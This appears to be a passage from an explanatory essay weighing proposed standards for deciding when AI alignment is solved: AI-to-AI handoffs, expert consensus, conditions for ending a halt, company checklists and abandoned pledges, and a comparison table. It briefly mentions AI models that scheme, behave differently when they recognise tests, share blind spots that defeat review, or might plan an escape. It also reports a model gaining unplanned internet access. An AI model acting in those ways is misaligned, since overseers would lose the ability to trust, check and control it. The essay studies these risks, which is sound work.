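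The AIs would not have to be perfect at the start. Greenblatt hopes that good enough AIs will make their successors more aligned and wiser than themselves, and that those successors will do the same. He calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". To illustrate, suppose that an AI gets a share *e* of important decisions badly wrong, and that its successor's share is 5*e*<sup>2</sup>. An AI that starts at 10% builds a successor at 5%, which builds one at 1.25%, and serious mistakes soon almost disappear. An AI that starts at 30% builds a successor at 45%, which builds one that gets every important decision badly wrong.

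The boundary in this example is at 20%. Developers who could establish only that their AI was between 10% and 30% would not know whether they were starting a process that corrects its mistakes or one that multiplies them. The formula is made up. Greenblatt says it is unclear how the basin works or how easy it is to reach, but he is fairly confident that something like it exists. He guesses that the AIs, given a good start and about a month's lead over outside threats, would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

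One objection is that people can't hand over to AI safely unless they have already solved the core of the problem. They need an AI that does its honest best on work they can't check, which is very close to what Leike calls the hard problem. Greenblatt's 90% does not address this objection, because it assumes a good start. He says that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty, but he mostly assumes that somebody has dealt with it separately, and he assumes the same about models that behave differently because they recognise tests.

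The objection shows that a handoff cannot replace alignment research, but it may still require much less alignment. People would have to align an AI whose work they can partly understand, instead of one far beyond them. They could also hand over the research gradually, for example by letting AIs run experiments while people made the strategic decisions and monitored the results. If this worked, nobody would need to know in advance how to align every later system.

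Failure would be hard to detect, though. One reader of Leike's essay replied that science corrects itself because different researchers make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model share blind spots. If five reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they are copies of one model and always miss the same flaws, all five will miss it once in ten cases. The reader added that all research involves judgements, down to the choice of what to plot, so people could not check them all.

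Greenblatt does not recommend a rushed handoff if people can avoid one. He says it would pose huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. Ideally developers would have something like a safety case before each increase in capability, but he thinks this is unlikely.

### Agreement among experts

People who cannot judge a solution themselves can ask whether those who understand it agree that it works. In 2019 Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, said he found it hard to imagine checking a solution to alignment himself, just as he found it hard to imagine becoming convinced that an operating system was secure. But he said he would stop working on alignment if enough people he respected thought it was solved. He said agreement among Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares and Amodei would be enough, though he noted that the list favoured people he knew.

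This test is unusually clear because anyone can ask four people what they think. It has also been hard to pass, because Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. If the four did agree, their agreement would be more convincing because they disagree about so much else, since Amodei runs an AI company and two of the others would shut it down. But any one of them could block the result for a bad reason, and they could agree only about methods they had seen. Shlegeris was also deciding how to spend his own career, which requires much less evidence than deciding whether to launch a superintelligence.

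OpenAI adopted a broader version of this test in 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI said that success would include convincing the machine learning and safety communities that the problem was solved. The Future of Life Institute's statement also relies on experts, since it requires broad scientific consensus. It also requires strong public support, which surveys or a referendum could measure, though they would show what people want rather than whether the AI is safe.

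Neither text says how many experts have to agree. Suppose 90% think the risk is practically zero and the other 10% think there is a 50% chance of extinction. Most people would call that a broad consensus, but a government that weighted every expert equally would estimate the risk at 5%. The result also depends on which experts are polled. A poll of people still in alignment research would miss optimists who have left it, such as Garriga-Alonso. A poll that included everyone at AI companies would count many people who own shares in those companies.

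Some people object to banning superintelligence until experts agree, because experts may never agree before someone has built one. Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger know the same test results but disagree about systems that nobody has tested. If settling their disagreement requires evidence from a superintelligence, the ban would prevent anyone from getting that evidence.

Scientists have sometimes agreed that an unprecedented machine was safe before switching it on. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. Physicists who reviewed its safety in 2008 replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years, and the Earth was still here. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence, so experts would have to rely on theory and on evidence from weaker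 AI.

The objection is therefore plausible, but it assumes that experts cannot learn enough from weaker systems. Publishing and then testing predictions about each generation of models could narrow the disagreement without a superintelligence. Experts would also find it easier to agree on one design with stated safeguards than on superintelligence in general. If they still could not agree, that would be a reason for caution.

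### Conditions for ending a halt

MIRI's call for a halt until alignment is solved does not specify what evidence would be sufficient or who would decide. Yudkowsky's minimal bar could in theory serve as the evidence standard, but few people would support a government that lifted a ban because the chance of killing a billion people had fallen to 49%.

The campaign group PauseAI proposes a stricter test, under which developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only after there is a strong scientific consensus and proof that alignment is solved. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable and says that, if so, nobody should ever train such systems. Its position is therefore more consistent than that of people who support a "temporary" halt without considering that it might never end. But if "proof" means mathematical proof about an AI's effects on the world, nobody currently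 knows how to provide it.

Biologists once ended a pause on research without requiring so strong a test. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because the experiments might create dangerous organisms. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules, which were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk. They kept some experiments off limits. American authorities relaxed their own rules over the following years as the evidence became more reassuring.

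The scientists at the Asilomar conference specified which safeguards each kind of genetic engineering experiment required, so a laboratory could tell whether it was ready to start without anyone having to declare genetic engineering solved. A treaty on AI could similarly allow a little more capability each time developers met stated requirements. The comparison weakens as AI becomes more capable, because AI, unlike bacteria, might plan its escape. The scientists could also use strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory, whereas developers want AI that works well in the outside world.

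OpenAI ended its own halt in a similar way. It stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after one of them got limited access to the internet. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. OpenAI later introduced a central system that can stop any model within 35 seconds, and it now requires an approved safety justification for any task in which a model works as an agent. These are sensible repairs that outsiders could in principle inspect, but OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready to resume training, and it had an interest in resuming.

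### Checklists and dated goals

In 2024, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, published a checklist of what his company, or one in a similar position, would have to achieve for superhuman AI to go well. The checklist has three stages: preparing for AI that could transform society, using such AI to help with safety research, and living with broadly superhuman systems. One goal for the first stage is to have "largely" solved the problem of training early transformative systems to behave as intended.

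A checklist shows people what remains to be done, and different people can judge different items. But people can still argue about whether the company has met an item that depends on the word "largely". And if the list is incomplete, the company could meet every item and AI could still be unsafe, which is Mowshowitz's worry about OpenAI's safeguards.

Companies can set goals precise enough to check when the subject is narrow. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, nearly three months early. The company compared the method with bounties that ran from April to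 September.

The goal had a date and a stated comparison, and Anthropic could have failed it, although Anthropic also judged the result. Writing such a goal for a superintelligence's motives would be much harder, because there is no equivalent of the bug bounty to compare against.

Forecasting websites face the same difficulty, since every question needs a rule for settling it. Metaculus, one of the largest, defines "weakly general AI" by a set of tests that a single system must pass, including a version of the Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. People can dispute the choice of tests, but they can usually tell whether a system has passed. There is no comparable set of tests for whether alignment is solved, so a question about it would probably have to rely on a panel or survey of experts, which would have all the problems of a consensus test.

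### Commitments that companies dropped

A test is of little use if the people who set it can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team a deadline of July 2027 to reach its goal. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that the company disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, left for Anthropic. Disbanding the team doesn't show that its goal was impossible, and OpenAI continued to do alignment research, but nobody can now judge whether the team would have met its deadline.

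Anthropic's pledge to pause was closer to a test of whether a system is dangerous. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. In February 2026 it replaced this with a more flexible policy. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

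Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member as saying the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic instead promised to publish safety plans and risk reports, some of which outsiders would review.

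The argument has some force, because another model may add little danger if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one, and a careful company that fell behind would have less influence. But if every company reasons this way, each can cite the others to justify releasing increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic's old policy made permission depend on its own safety measures, while the new one makes it depend partly on what other companies have done. This is a strong argument for a rule that binds every company, as OpenAI also says in its proposal for shared thresholds.

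Anthropic was still willing to hold back after dropping the pledge. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. InfoCom instead describes the decision as a six-week delay to the first stage of training new frontier models, which Anthropic said it had made independently of any safety incidents. A fixed-length delay ends on schedule, regardless of what researchers have learned by then.

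### What named advocates have asked for

The table compares the standards that people and organisations have stated. "Not stated" means the source leaves the point open.

| Advocate | Standard | Who would decide | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people | Not stated | Only by estimating the chance beforehand |
| MIRI, for ending a halt | The alignment problem has been solved | Not stated | Not until someone defines "solved" |
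| PauseAI | Strong scientific consensus and proof | Scientists, by a process not stated | Consensus, yes; proof, not with present methods |
| Future of Life Institute | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Scientists and the public, by a process not stated | Yes, once someone says how much agreement is enough |
| Shlegeris, in 2019 | Yudkowsky, Christiano, Soares and Amodei agree that alignment is solved | Those four people | Yes, by asking them |
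| Leike, for a handoff | An AI as good as people at alignment research, which they trust more than themselves | The researchers who would rely on it | Ability, yes; trustworthiness, only partly |
| Greenblatt, for a handoff | AIs that do not scheme, do uncheckable work faithfully and improve their successors | The people handing over, perhaps in a rush | Only partly |
| Altman and Brockman | Sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold | Society, by a process not stated | Not until someone sets the thresholds |
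| Bowman | A list of goals for each stage of development | Not stated | Some items |
| Carlsmith | Safe access to the main benefits of superintelligent agents | Not stated | Only after someone has built them |
| Russell | An extinction risk of at most one in 100 million per year | Governments | Not with present methods |
| Yampolskiy | People can explain, predict and verify a superintelligence's choices | Not stated | He believes nobody can meet it |
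| Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* | Not stated | Not stated | There is no completion test to check |
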